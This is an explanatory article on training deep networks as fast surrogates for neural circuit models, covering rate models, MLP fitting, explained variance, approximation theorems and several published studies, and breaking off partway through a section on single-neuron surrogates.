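# Deep networks as surrogates for neural circuit models: how they are fitted, and what tests in changed environments show

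## What is a surrogate for a neural circuit model, and why build one?

A neural circuit model is a set of equations that describes how a group of connected neurons turns inputs into activity. Some of these models take minutes or hours to run once. A surrogate is a deep network trained to approximate such a model and run faster. To build one, a modeller runs the circuit model many times, records the inputs and outputs, and adjusts the network until it returns nearly the same output for the same input. Engineers have long used fast approximations of slow simulations, and neuroscientists took up the practice more recently.

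### Neurons, firing rates and circuit models

A neuron receives signals on branching extensions called dendrites, combines them in its cell body and sends its own signal down a fibre called the axon. That signal is a spike, a voltage pulse of about 100 millivolts that lasts a millisecond or two. The textbook *Neuronal Dynamics*, by Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues, explains that spikes carry information in their number and timing, not their shape, because the spikes of any one neuron look alike. Neurons connect at synapses, which can be excitatory or inhibitory. A spike arriving at an excitatory synapse raises the receiving neuron's voltage by about one millivolt, and a spike at an inhibitory synapse lowers it. The neuron fires a spike when its voltage reaches a threshold some 20 to 30 millivolts above rest, which takes roughly 20 to 50 incoming spikes in quick succession.

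The firing rate is the number of spikes in a stretch of time divided by the length of that stretch: ten spikes in half a second make 20 hertz. A rate model drops the individual spikes and keeps only these numbers. In a simple version, neuron $j$ fires at the rate

$$F_j = \Big[\sum_i w_{ij} f_i - T_j\Big]_+$$

where $f_i$ is the rate of input neuron $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the strength of its connection to neuron $j$ (negative if the connection is inhibitory), $T_j$ is a threshold, and the brackets with the plus sign turn any negative result into zero. Suppose three inputs fire at 10, 4 and 2 hertz through connections of strength 1, 0.5 and −1, and the threshold is 6. The weighted sum is 10 + 2 − 2 = 10, and the neuron fires at 4 hertz. If the first input drops to 3 hertz, the sum falls to 3, below the threshold, and the neuron is silent. Liu, Mavor-Parker and Barry (2022), in *Functional Connectome*,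 used a rule of this type, with a scaling constant in front of the sum, for their place cells, which are neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular part of a room.

A neuron's firing rate leaves out the timing of its spikes. In *What's Different with Spiking Neurons?*, Gerstner calculates that at typical cortical rates a neuron would need 100 to 500 milliseconds to collect the five or ten spikes for a sensible average. People can sort a picture into one of two classes in less than 200 milliseconds, and the signal passes through several neurons in that time, so the brain cannot be averaging over time at every step. Averaging over many similar neurons at the same moment avoids this delay. In the hippocampus, the exact timing of spikes also carries information that the rate lacks.

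Detailed biophysical models are at the opposite extreme from rate models. The modeller divides each cell's branching shape into small compartments, each with its own voltage and ion channels (pores through which charged particles cross the cell's membrane), and solves the resulting differential equations in tiny time steps. Deistler, Kadhim and colleagues (2025), in *Jaxley*, simulated 2,000 such neurons with a million synapses. The program updated 3.92 million changing quantities every 0.025 milliseconds of simulated time, and took 21 seconds on one graphics processor to simulate a fifth of a second of activity. The University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo (UEC, 2025) reported a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the supercomputer Fugaku.

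Integrate-and-fire models lie in between. Each neuron's voltage adds up its inputs, leaks back towards rest, and resets after a spike whose shape is not modelled. Zhang and Young (2020), in *DNN-assisted statistical analysis of a model of local cortical circuits*, built a surrogate for a model of this kind, with 225 excitatory and 75 inhibitory neurons that represent a generic patch of cortex. Their surrogate takes seven numbers as input, four for the strengths of the connections among the neurons and three for the drive from outside, and outputs the mean firing rates of the excitatory and inhibitory populations. It has to reproduce only this input-output mapping, so it leaves out the circuit model's thousand or so changing voltages and conductances.

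### The brain, the model and the surrogate

A surrogate is trained on a circuit model, which itself describes the brain. Zhang and Young call their network "a model of the original neuronal model". The ground truth for a surrogate is the circuit model's output, not recordings from an animal.

A surrogate can match its simulator closely even when the simulator is a poor match for the real neuron. Ghafourpour, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale*, measured both errors for single human neurons. They trained a network on detailed simulations of inhibitory cells from the human cortex, compared the network with the simulator, and then compared the simulator with recordings from the cells. For one type, the fast-spiking parvalbumin cells, the network's voltage traces differed from the simulator's by 1.73 percent, while the simulator's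 differed from the recordings by 12.97 percent. For the number of spikes, the two errors were 19.27 and 42.50 percent. The network's error was larger on only one measure, as it missed firing altogether in 1.87 percent of cases, against 0.59 percent for the simulator. There were only one or two recordings per cell. Ghafourpour and colleagues conclude that improving the simulator may matter as much as improving the surrogate. Judging by these figures, it may matter more.

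A good surrogate also reproduces its model's faults. In real cortex, a neuron's firing rate often follows an S-shaped curve as its input grows. Zhang and Young used their surrogate to search the plausible parameter settings and found very few that gave a pronounced S. Direct simulations of three example settings agreed closely with the surrogate, so the fault lies in the 300-neuron model, which lacks something the cortex has. Training the surrogate further on that model would not correct the fault.

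### The network and its training

The plainest deep network in use as a surrogate is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a stack of layers with no memory of earlier inputs. If $h_k$ are the numbers that come out of one layer, unit $j$ of the next layer computes

$$h'_j = \sigma\Big(\sum_k W_{jk}\,h_k + b_j\Big)$$

where the weights $W_{jk}$ and the offset $b_j$ are adjustable and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function. Zhang and Young chose the sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues chose the rectifier, or ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The last layer usually omits $\sigma$ so that the outputs can take any value. Between its seven inputs and two outputs, Zhang and Young's network has hidden layers of 800, 200 and 200 units.

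If $\sigma$ is a rectifier and $b_j = -T_j$, the formula for one layer is the same as the rate model's, so a single layer could represent a place-cell rule of that type exactly. But training does not tie any hidden unit to a particular neuron, and a network with several hidden layers can produce the same outputs in many other ways.

Training starts from random weights. For each input $x_i$ in the training data the circuit model has supplied an output $y_i$, and the network, with all its weights and offsets gathered into $\theta$, produces its own answer $h(x_i;\theta)$. The squared error adds up the misses:

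$$L(\theta) = \sum_i \big(h(x_i;\theta) - y_i\big)^2$$

The training program then computes the gradient of $L$, the direction in which small changes to the weights increase the error fastest. It moves the weights a short step the opposite way, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\nabla L$, where $\alpha$ sets the length of the step, and repeats this until the error stops falling. $L$ depends on the circuit only through its outputs, so two circuits with the same outputs would train the network identically.

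A network with enough weights can reproduce its training pairs and still do badly on new ones, so modellers divide their data. Training pairs set the weights, validation pairs guide choices such as the number of layers, and test pairs give the final score and should not influence any choice. Liu and colleagues generated 10,000 training pairs, 1,000 validation pairs and 1,000 test pairs. In their trials on artificial circuits, however, they chose the network's size by its test error, which inflates the scores, though probably not by much, since they averaged over 30 training runs. All three sets normally come from the same source, so a test score measures how well the network does on new inputs similar to those it was trained on.

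A squared error is hard to read by itself, because it depends on how much the outputs vary in the first place. Explained variance supplies the scale: it is one minus the surrogate's squared error divided by the error of always predicting the mean. For the MLP that Liu and colleagues trained on the simplest of their artificial circuits, the sum goes like this:

Error of the network: 0.1099. Error of always predicting the mean: 0.7493.
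Explained variance: 1 − 0.1099 / 0.7493 ≈ 0.85, or 85 percent.

Explained variance is 1 for a perfect surrogate and 0 for one that does no better than always predicting the mean. It can rank fits differently from raw error. The MLP fitted an artificial circuit with feedback connections better than a more complicated circuit, explaining 73 percent of the variance compared with 67 percent, although its raw error was higher on the feedback circuit (0.2678 compared with 0.2472). The rankings differ because always predicting the mean gave an error of 0.9991 on the feedback circuit but only 0.7593 on the complicated one.

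### What the universal approximation theorem guarantees

The usual ground for expecting an MLP to fit a circuit model at all is a theorem. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, proved that a single hidden layer is enough. Take any continuous function $g$, any closed and bounded region $K$ of its inputs, and any tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$. Then some number $q$ of hidden units, with suitable weights, gives a network

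$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{q} \beta_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x + b_j) \quad\text{with}\quad |f(x)-g(x)| < \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } x \text{ in } K.$$

Here $\sigma$ can be any squashing function, meaning one that rises from 0 to 1 and never decreases. The rectifier is not a squashing function, but the difference of two rectifiers, $\mathrm{ReLU}(s)-\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)$, is one, so the result also holds for ReLU networks. Hornik and colleagues also covered networks with several outputs or several hidden layers. They covered functions with jumps too, though for these the network may be badly wrong on a small fraction of inputs. Hornik (1991) later extended the result to more choices of $\sigma$, again for closed and bounded regions.

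The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist. Gradient descent may not find them, and Hornik and colleagues leave open how large $q$ must be. They list inadequate learning, too few hidden units, and the lack of a deterministic relation between input and output as possible causes of failure in practice. The last matters for noisy circuits, because a network that returns one output per input can at best match the average response.

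The theorem also does not determine how many training pairs a modeller needs. With only 500 simulated parameter settings, Zhang and Young brought the mean error down to about 1 hertz. They attribute this to the simplicity of their mapping, in which the excitatory rate rises or falls steadily with nearly every parameter that affects it much. A more irregular mapping could require far more data.

When a surrogate is used in a new environment, the restriction to $K$ is the one that matters, because there is no guarantee outside $K$. For example, if every training input to the neuron with a threshold of 6 has a weighted sum above 6, the rule "subtract 6" fits all the data perfectly without a rectifier. For a weighted sum of 3, this rule gives −3 hertz, while the circuit gives zero. A test set from the same range as the training data would not reveal the difference.

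### Reasons for building one

Most accounts list speed first among the reasons to build a surrogate, which often runs thousands of times faster than the original model. Modellers mostly use that speed to search for parameter values that make a circuit model match data, because some parameters cannot be measured directly. In *Optimizing Biophysical Large-Scale Brain Circuit Models With Deep Neural Networks*, Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2025) worked with a model of interacting brain regions that has ten unknown parameters, and a single search means evaluating 10,000 candidate settings. Their surrogate predicts whether a setting gives plausible firing rates and, if so, how closely the simulated activity would match brain scans, without producing the activity itself. They still ran the real simulator on the shortlisted settings before choosing one, so the final choice did not rest on the surrogate's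 predictions alone.

Another reason to build a surrogate is to obtain derivatives, which describe how the output changes when each parameter moves a little. Modellers can use them to improve a parameter setting step by step, but repeated simulation of a spiking network is a poor way to estimate them. A trained deep network is a smooth function, and the method used to train it also computes its derivatives. Zhang and Young used these derivatives to adjust random settings towards target firing rates. A random setting had less than a 0.01 percent chance of hitting a target, but after adjustment, on average more than 90 percent of starting points reached a setting that hit the target according to the surrogate. The successful settings differed widely. Many combinations of drive and connection strength gave the same two rates, so the combination that produced them could not be inferred from the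 rates alone.

Derivatives are now a weaker reason to build a surrogate, because the *Jaxley* simulator computes them directly from the biophysical equations. Deistler and colleagues used it to obtain derivatives for 3.2 million parameters of their 2,000-neuron network in 144 seconds. Estimating them by changing one parameter at a time would have taken more than two years. A modeller who can write a model in such a simulator no longer needs a surrogate to get derivatives, although each derivative calculation still takes several times as much computation as a run of the simulation.

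More ambitiously, Liu and colleagues want eventually to train a network on recordings and fully replace a biological circuit with it, so that neuroscientists can run quick, non-invasive experiments on the network. Angione, Silverman and Yaneske (2022) would object. In *Using machine learning as a surrogate model for agent-based simulations*, they argue that a surrogate is only an aid to understanding the original simulation, so anyone who wants to test the simulation's assumptions against new evidence should go back to the original. Their simulations concern social care, but the point also applies to neural circuits.

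The disagreement depends on where the surrogate has to work. In a parameter search, it needs to be accurate only within the range of its training data, and researchers can check its answer with the simulator. An experiment on a surrogate is worth doing mainly in conditions where nobody has yet run the circuit model. Liu and colleagues trained a surrogate for place cells in one square room, reported fair predictions in rooms with other shapes and added barriers, and inferred that the network had learned the mapping rather than memorising the first room. But a network can match a circuit over a wide range of inputs without containing its rule, as the neuron with the missing rectifier shows, so it is unclear what a surrogate has learned when it works in a new environment.

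## How is a network fitted to a circuit's inputs and outputs?

Fitting a surrogate takes seven steps. The modeller chooses which quantities count as inputs and outputs, samples a set of inputs, runs the circuit model on each, chooses a type of network, trains it, tries several sizes, and tests the result on new input-output pairs. In early experiments, Zhang and Young followed all seven steps for the cortical surrogate they published in 2020, and Liu and colleagues did so in 2022 when they tried out their method on artificial circuits before turning to place cells.

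### Choosing inputs and outputs

The seven inputs of the cortical surrogate, four connection strengths and three strengths of outside drive, stay constant throughout a run of the circuit model. Zhang and Young kept one connection strength as an absolute value and turned the other three into ratios, because earlier modelling had led them to suspect that raising or lowering all four together changes the rates very little. As they suspected, the trained surrogate's outputs depend only weakly on the absolute strength. They also entered the drive to the inhibitory neurons as a multiple of the drive to the excitatory ones.

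Liu and colleagues kept the circuit fixed and trained their surrogate to map the spike counts of 16 input neurons to the rates of 16 output neurons. Their surrogate represents one circuit with one set of connections, whereas Zhang and Young's represents a whole family of circuits, because a stronger connection in the cortical model is just a different input to the surrogate. Liu and colleagues' surrogate has no input for connection strength, and when they made large random changes to the connections, their trained networks did worse than untrained ones.

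The artificial circuits of Liu and colleagues are themselves deep networks, with 16 inputs, four hidden layers of 256 neurons and 16 outputs. The connection strengths come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each connection has an even chance of deletion, because real neurons connect sparsely. Each neuron gets one of nine nonlinear functions at random, to imitate the variety among real cells. There are four versions of the circuit:

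- The feed-forward circuit has only connections from each layer to the next.
- The skip circuit adds connections that jump over layers.
- The feedback circuit instead adds connections that run from later layers to earlier ones.
- The complex circuit has all of these, plus inhibition between neurons in the same layer, strongest between close neighbours.

No recording constrains any of the connection strengths. Liu and colleagues call the complex circuit realistic because its output varies in many directions, but many random networks would pass that test. The feed-forward circuit is also very similar in kind to the network trained to imitate it, which should make it an easy case.

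### Sampling and simulating

Zhang and Young gave each of their seven inputs a plausible range, taken from indirect measurements and earlier models, and drew settings uniformly at random within those ranges. The drive to the excitatory neurons, for instance, could be anywhere from 25 to 3,000 input spikes per second. They drew 20,000 settings for training and another 10,000 for testing. Only about a tenth of the training settings produced rates like those of active cortex, which they took to mean an excitatory rate of 5 to 30 hertz and an inhibitory rate 2.5 to 5.5 times as high. The other settings helped define the mapping around the edges of that region, but most of the computing went into simulating activity that an active cortex does not show.

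For each setting, they simulated three seconds of activity, discarded the first second, during which the network settled, and counted spikes in the remaining two. One run took seven to ten seconds on a desktop processor. At that speed, doing the 20,000 training runs one after another takes about two days, and the test runs take about one more.

The number of simulations needed depends strongly on the ranges. Zhang and Young repeated the exercise with a box about five times as wide in each direction, which makes its volume $5^7 \approx 78{,}000$ times as large. Of 40,000 random points in the large box, fewer than one on average should land in the original one. A network trained on those points still predicted the rates inside the original box to about 1 hertz, but 500 points drawn from the original box were enough for the same accuracy. A poor initial guess at the ranges can therefore multiply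 the number of simulations by 80, even for a mapping this well behaved.

Liu and colleagues generated artificial spike trains by drawing the gaps between spikes from a gamma distribution, which imitates the short pause a real neuron needs after each spike. They counted the spikes in short time bins, passed the counts through the circuit, added a little noise to the outputs, and rescaled each output to a common spread. Each input neuron kept one mean rate, close to 10, for the whole data set, so the 10,000 training patterns differ only through chance variation in the counts. A circuit in a changing world would receive more varied inputs, and Liu and colleagues list the fixed rates among the simplifications they would like to remove.

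### Choosing and training the network

Both experiments mainly used plain MLPs. Zhang and Young had no reason to use a more specialised network, since seven constant numbers have no structure in space or time for it to exploit. Liu and colleagues also trained recurrent networks, which keep a memory of earlier inputs, on the two circuits with feedback. Both groups trained their networks with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step length separately for each weight.

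Zhang and Young got far lower test errors with the sigmoid as the nonlinear function than with the rectifier. Firing rates vary smoothly with the settings, but a rectifier network computes a surface of flat pieces that meet at creases, so it needs many small pieces to approximate the rates. Its second derivatives are also zero everywhere except at the creases, and Zhang and Young needed second derivatives to study how the rates curve as the drive grows. Liu and colleagues used only rectifiers, but a sigmoid might have worked better because several of the functions in their artificial neurons are smooth.

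Some choices in fitting a network affect its accuracy for reasons not yet known. Zhang and Young, for example, could not explain why the test error more than doubled when they multiplied all the output values by 0.01 before training. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by rescaling their outputs, though they may not have done so for that reason.

### Searching over sizes

The fitting procedure does not determine how large the network should be, so modellers try several sizes. Liu and colleagues tried 64 combinations of depth and width, with one to eight hidden layers and eight widths from 2 to 256 units per layer. They trained for 50 passes through the data, averaged the final error over 30 repeats, and kept the combination with the lowest error on the test set, not the validation set. All 30 repeats used the same 1,000 test pairs, so averaging does not remove the chance that the chosen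 combination happened to suit those pairs, but with that many pairs the effect should be small.

Liu and colleagues also interpret the result biologically, describing the best networks as a match for the circuits because they had 256 units per layer and "a similar number of hidden layers". But 256 was the largest width they tried, and it was best for all four circuits and both kinds of network, as one would expect if the error were still falling at that width. A width of 512 might have done better, and then the match would have disappeared. The depths do not agree well either. Every circuit had four hidden layers, but the best MLPs had four, three, two and five, and the best recurrent network for the complex circuit had eight, again the largest number they tried.

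Other evidence also suggests that a surrogate's size is a poor guide to the size of its circuit. Zhang and Young found that width hardly mattered once a network had more weights than training pairs, and that depth was not crucial either. Their network has 1,200 hidden units for a circuit of 300 neurons. In the place-cell experiment, the same kind of search selected six hidden layers of 256 units, although a single layer could represent the circuit's rule exactly. The best size depends on the amount of data, how long the network is trained and how easily gradient descent can fit it at least as much as on the size of the circuit.

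### Testing the result

Zhang and Young measured the test error with 200 to 20,000 training pairs. The average error fell from about 1 hertz with 500 pairs to about 0.1 hertz with 20,000, which is a drop from about 10 percent to 1 percent for an excitatory rate of 10 hertz. The errors were roughly the same size at all firing rates, so the relative error is largest for quiet networks. Some of the remaining 0.1 hertz must come from the simulator, because a two-second spike count with random input varies from run to run.

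Between those sizes the error fell roughly as $n^{-2/3}$, where $n$ is the number of training pairs. A fortyfold increase in data should reduce the error by a factor of $40^{2/3} \approx 12$, which agrees with the drop from 1 hertz to 0.1. The usual worry about problems with many inputs is that the data needed to fill the input space grow exponentially with the number of inputs. With seven inputs, the error would then fall as $n^{-1/7}$, and the same increase in data would have reduced it by a factor of only 1.7. Zhang and Young caution that other circuits may not have a mapping as simple as this one.

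The trained network evaluates 10,000 settings in about a second on a graphics processor, or a tenth of a millisecond each. A simulation takes seven to ten seconds, so the network is 70,000 to 100,000 times faster. Part of the difference comes from the hardware and from evaluating many settings at once, and Zhang and Young accept that better simulation code would narrow the gap, though not close it. Building the surrogate is worthwhile only if the modeller needs many more evaluations than the 30,000 simulations used to build and test it.

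Liu and colleagues report the squared error of their best networks along with the error of always predicting the mean. Explained variance puts the four circuits on one scale:

| Circuit | Network | Hidden layers | Test error | Error of predicting the mean | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | MLP | 4 | 0.1099 | 0.7493 | 85% |
| Skip | MLP | 3 | 0.0881 | 0.8530 | 90% |
| Feedback | MLP | 2 | 0.2678 | 0.9991 | 73% |
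| Feedback | Recurrent | 3 | 0.2594 | 0.9991 | 74% |
| Complex | MLP | 5 | 0.2472 | 0.7593 | 67% |
| Complex | Recurrent | 8 | 0.2196 | 0.7593 | 71% |

Liu and colleagues describe these results as "high accuracy" in their abstract. That is defensible, if generous, for the feed-forward and skip circuits, but the networks leave between a quarter and a third of the variance unexplained for the feedback and complex circuits. For the MLP on the complex circuit, the unexplained share is 0.326, so the typical error is $\sqrt{0.326} \approx 0.57$ times the typical spread of the outputs. In their text, Liu and colleagues compare the networks with a baseline that always predicts the mean. All the networks beat it easily, but it is a very weak baseline.

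The shortfall probably comes from the mapping between the circuit's inputs and outputs. A random network with four hidden layers can turn small differences in its input into large and irregular differences in its output, which are much harder to fit than a firing rate that rises or falls steadily. The noise is unlikely to explain the shortfall, because its standard deviation was only 0.01 before rescaling, which is tiny for any output that varies much. The size of the fitted network is not an obvious cause either. The best MLP for the feed-forward circuit has about 206,000 weights and offsets, close to the roughly 207,000 in Zhang and Young's surrogate, which left almost no variance unexplained.

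To see how much data the networks need, Liu and colleagues also trained them on random subsets of the 10,000 pairs from the complex circuit, for up to 1,000 passes, and recorded the lowest error each network reached. With only 200 pairs, the MLP's error was 22.9 percent higher than with all 10,000, and the recurrent network's was 32.2 percent higher. With 1,600 pairs, the MLP's error was no longer significantly higher, and the recurrent network's was 9.7 percent higher. Liu and colleagues conclude that the networks are extremely data efficient and compare this to the efficiency of the brain.

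The same numbers may reflect a ceiling on the MLP's accuracy rather than efficient learning. If the percentages apply to the errors in the table, an MLP trained on 200 pairs explains about 60 percent of the variance, and one trained on 10,000 explains 67 percent. The last sixfold increase in data, from 1,600 to 10,000 pairs, barely reduced the error. At the rate Zhang and Young observed, it would have cut the error by more than a factor of three. This plateau suggests that something other than the number of examples limited the MLP. One candidate is its lack of memory, since the complex circuit has feedback and the recurrent network did somewhat better, but it gained only four points. The MLPs also began to overfit after 100 to 200 passes through the training data, improving on the training pairs while getting worse on the test pairs.

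### Using the surrogate's derivatives

Zhang and Young built their surrogate to answer questions about the circuit model, and most of the answers came from its derivatives. In the search for settings that hit a target pair of firing rates, each step moved the current setting $P$ so that the surrogate's prediction $\hat O(P)$ came closer to the target:

$$P \leftarrow P - \alpha\,\nabla \hat O(P)\,\big(\hat O(P) - O_{\text{target}}\big)$$

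The search uses the same gradient descent that trains a network, but the weights stay fixed and the inputs change. Zhang and Young used 100 random starting points for each target and 10,000 steps for each start. They moved any setting that left the box of allowed settings back to its edge, and accepted settings whose predicted rates came within 0.2 hertz of the target. Then they ran the circuit model on the accepted settings. The simulated rates were mostly close to the target, though the errors exceeded the usual 0.1 hertz and were largest near the edge of the box. Such errors are expected, because a search for settings where the surrogate predicts a particular rate will also find settings where that prediction is wrong. They suggest running a few extra simulations during the search to correct the surrogate locally.

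Zhang and Young also used the surrogate's derivatives to study a paradoxical effect, in which extra drive to inhibitory neurons makes them fire less. This happens in some networks because the added inhibition suppresses the excitatory neurons so much that the inhibitory neurons lose more input than they gained. Theorists had derived the conditions for this effect in simple rate models, but nobody could do the same for a network of spiking neurons. They evaluated the surrogate at 500,000 random settings and kept the roughly 10% that gave realistic firing rates. At each of these, they recorded whether the inhibitory rate rose or fell when the inhibitory drive grew relative to the excitatory drive. Simulating all 500,000 settings directly would take 40 to 58 days of continuous running, without computing any derivatives.

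Zhang and Young next looked for a rule that predicts the sign. They used logistic regression, which separates two classes with a single flat boundary. It predicted the sign correctly in about 83 percent of cases from the seven settings alone, and in about 67 percent from the two most informative settings. Adding the two firing rates raised accuracy to 97 percent. The excitatory rate $r^E$ and the excitatory drive $\eta^E$ alone gave 94 percent. The boundary is close to a straight line, $r^E = c\,\eta^E$, and the reversal occurs above it, where the excitatory neurons fire a lot for the drive they receive, which the paper calls a state of high gain.

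All of these percentages measure agreement with the surrogate's own derivatives. Zhang and Young re-simulated the tuned settings and three curves of firing rate against drive, but they report no simulation that checks the sign of a derivative. A surrogate can predict rates accurately and still have the wrong slopes. Suppose the true inhibitory rate falls steadily by 1 hertz across the drive ratio's range, and the surrogate adds a ripple of 0.1 hertz that repeats five times over that range. The surrogate's error never exceeds 0.1 hertz, but the ripple's slope reaches about 3 hertz per range, three times the true slope, so the surrogate's rate sometimes rises where the true rate falls.

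A smooth network trained on 20,000 points probably does not ripple like that. The paradox is also well established in theory, and the excitatory rate responded to the most influential settings in the expected directions. The result is least reliable at the boundary between the two regimes, where the slope passes through zero and a small error can flip its sign. Simulating a few hundred settings, each with slightly more and slightly less inhibitory drive, would check the result directly with little computation, provided the simulations ran long enough to average out the noise. Zhang and Young say that a surrogate's statistics suggest a behaviour of the circuit but do not prove it.

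The check would matter because Zhang and Young use the result to explain why neurons in the visual cortex often respond less when a pattern extends beyond the small area of the visual field that drives them. Inhibitory neurons show this suppression too. Zhang and Young propose that, as the pattern grows, the drive to excitatory neurons levels off before the drive to inhibitory neurons does. In a high-gain network, both rates would then fall, as they do in recordings. This explanation depends on both the right signs and their hypothesis about the drive.

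### Circuit-level surrogates in 2025 and 2026

More recent projects run far more simulations and check more of their results against the simulator. Zeng and colleagues trained their 2025 surrogate, a set of MLPs, on 640,000 samples. To get these, they ran an ordinary parameter search with the real simulator on 64 averaged brains and kept every candidate the search tried, instead of sampling uniformly from a box of parameter values. The training data are therefore concentrated in the regions that a later search is likely to visit. They also divided their 1,029 participants into training, validation and test groups before any averaging, so no test brain included data from anyone in the training group. They used only the validation group to choose the network's settings.

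The surrogate of Zeng and colleagues predicted whether a parameter setting gives plausible firing rates with 90 percent accuracy, compared with 61 percent for always answering yes. Its predictions of how badly a setting fits the brain scans correlated at 0.95 or better with the simulator's values. Earlier versions were less accurate, and their small errors built up over the rounds of the search, so the final parameters were significantly worse than those found with the real simulator. Zeng and colleagues therefore judged the finished surrogate on the search itself, and compared the settings it found by running the simulator on them. The surrogate evaluates a setting 2,000 times faster than the simulator, but the whole procedure is only about 50 times faster because the final checks still use the simulator. Generating the training data also took 31 hours on 91 processor cores.

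Other groups train the network in the opposite direction, from outputs to parameters. Because many parameter settings give the same rates, these networks return a range of possible settings. Müller-Komorowska and Fukai (2026), in *Compensation of hyperexcitability with simulation-based inference*, modelled a circuit of 500 excitatory cells and two kinds of inhibitory cell, with 32 unknown parameters. They ran 2.62 million simulations and reduced each to seven summary numbers, such as the mean rate and the strength of various rhythms. Their network takes the seven numbers and returns a probability distribution over all 32 parameters. *Deep inverse modeling reveals dynamic-dependent invariances in neural circuits mechanisms* describes a similar system, trained only on simulations, that returns many circuit configurations consistent with a recording.

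Müller-Komorowska and Fukai tested the calibration of their first fit by simulating from known parameters and checking whether the true values fell equally often at every rank within the network's estimated distributions. The estimates were unreliable for several parameters, so they ran four more rounds of 20,000 simulations each, with parameters drawn from the region that was plausible under the current estimate, and retrained the network. When they simulated 1,000 parameter sets from the final estimate for healthy activity, the target lay well within the results. For pathologically high activity, two of the seven target numbers lay outside the middle half of the simulated values. They also changed individual parameters in the simulator itself to see their effects, a kind of check missing from Zhang and Young's derivative analysis.

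Improved simulators can now do some of the fitting without a separate network. In *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit*, Ito, Haufler and colleagues (2026) trained a model of mouse visual cortex with about 67,000 spiking neurons and 24 million connections directly on recorded activity, using a simulator that computes the gradients itself. Spikes have no usable derivative, so the simulator substitutes a smooth function for each spike when it computes the gradient. Training took about 6.5 hours on one graphics processor. A model trained without biological limits on its connection strengths could still reproduce the activity, but its wiring no longer followed the same rules, so fitting the outputs did not determine the wiring even with the circuit's structure built in.

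For some models it is possible to derive a fast approximation from the equations, with no training data at all. Wang, Tao and Xiao (2025), in *Finite-state Markovian surrogates for long-time neuronal state distributions and firing rates*, divide the range of a neuron's voltage into small cells and calculate how often neurons move from one cell to another. The firing rate is then the flow of neurons across the threshold. They compared this with direct simulations of networks of 300 excitatory and 100 inhibitory neurons at 5,000 parameter settings. A simple version, which assumes that the average input is constant in time, followed most changes in connection strength and drive. It failed when they varied how quickly the synapses act, and the equations show why. Let $H$ be the average number of inputs waiting to take effect, $\tau$ the time the synapse takes, $f$ the firing rate of the sending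 neurons and $c$ the average number of connections that deliver each spike. Then

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = -\frac{H}{\tau} + c f$$

If $H$ is constant, the left side is zero and the input arrival rate, $H/\tau$, equals $cf$. The synaptic time drops out, so the predicted rates barely change with $\tau$, although the simulated rates change a lot. A version that tracks $H$ over time reduced the errors to small values in most cases.

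## When is a plain feedforward network not enough?

A multilayer perceptron has no memory of earlier inputs. A surrogate needs that memory if it turns incoming spikes into outgoing spikes one millisecond at a time, because a neuron's response depends on the input it received over the past tens of milliseconds. Zhang and Young's cortical surrogate did not need it because its inputs stay constant.

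### Why spikes are hard to predict

In an integrate-and-fire neuron, the voltage relative to rest is a fading sum of past inputs:

$$V(t)=\sum_i w_i\sum_{t_i<t} e^{-(t-t_i)/\tau}$$

Here $w_i$ is the strength of synapse $i$, the $t_i$ are the times when spikes arrived there, and $\tau$ sets how quickly their effect fades. If $\tau$ is 20 milliseconds, a spike keeps 37 percent of its effect after 20 milliseconds and less than 2 percent after 80. Because the neuron resets after it spikes, its response also depends on its own recent spikes.

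Near the spike threshold, a small voltage error can add or remove a spike. Suppose the circuit model's voltage peaks half a millivolt below threshold and the surrogate's voltage is 0.6 millivolts too high. The surrogate then fires when the model does not. If the peak were ten millivolts lower, the same error would not cause a spike. Noise inside the neuron also means that, near threshold, the same stimulus sometimes triggers a spike and sometimes does not, and a single voltage trace cannot show both outcomes. *Conditional Flow Matching for Single-Neuron Electrophysiology* (2026) describes a network that generates a range of traces instead.

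Spikes are also rare. A neuron that fires once a second has one millisecond with a spike for every 999 without, so a network that never predicts a spike is right 99.9 percent of the time. Modellers therefore prefer to score networks by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the network assigns a higher spike probability to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

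### Ways to supply the past

The simplest remedy is to give the network a window of past input. The modeller builds a table with one row per synapse and one column per millisecond, and feeds it to an MLP as a long list of numbers. The network still has no memory, so it cannot use anything that happened before the window began. The list also grows quickly. For a cell with 1,278 input channels and a window of 43 milliseconds, the list has about 55,000 numbers, and a first layer of 128 units needs about seven million weights to process them.

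In a temporal convolutional network, each first-layer unit slides one set of weights along the recording, covering a short stretch of time at each position. Units in the next layer do the same with the first layer's outputs, so each added layer reaches further back in time. An MLP with a window is the special case in which only the first layer spans more than one millisecond.

Recurrent networks keep a set of numbers, the hidden state, which they update at every time step, so they aren't limited to a fixed window of past input. The best-known type is the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which learns when to store a value and when to discard it. A modeller can also feed a network's own past predictions back in as input. This is efficient for a neuron because its current voltage already reflects much of the earlier input.

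### From one hidden unit to seven layers

The size of network needed to reproduce a neuron model's behaviour depends heavily on how detailed the model is. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, began with an integrate-and-fire neuron that has 80 excitatory and 20 inhibitory synapses. They trained a network with a single hidden unit and an 80-millisecond window on 5,000 seconds of simulated activity, and it reached an AUC of 0.997. Its weights are positive for the excitatory synapses and negative for the inhibitory ones, although the input does not label the two kinds, and they shrink exponentially towards the past at a rate that reveals the neuron's time constant $\tau$. The unit receives only incoming spikes, so it cannot represent the drop in voltage after the neuron fires. This omission did little harm because the neuron fired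 only about twice a second and the effect of each drop probably faded within some tens of milliseconds.

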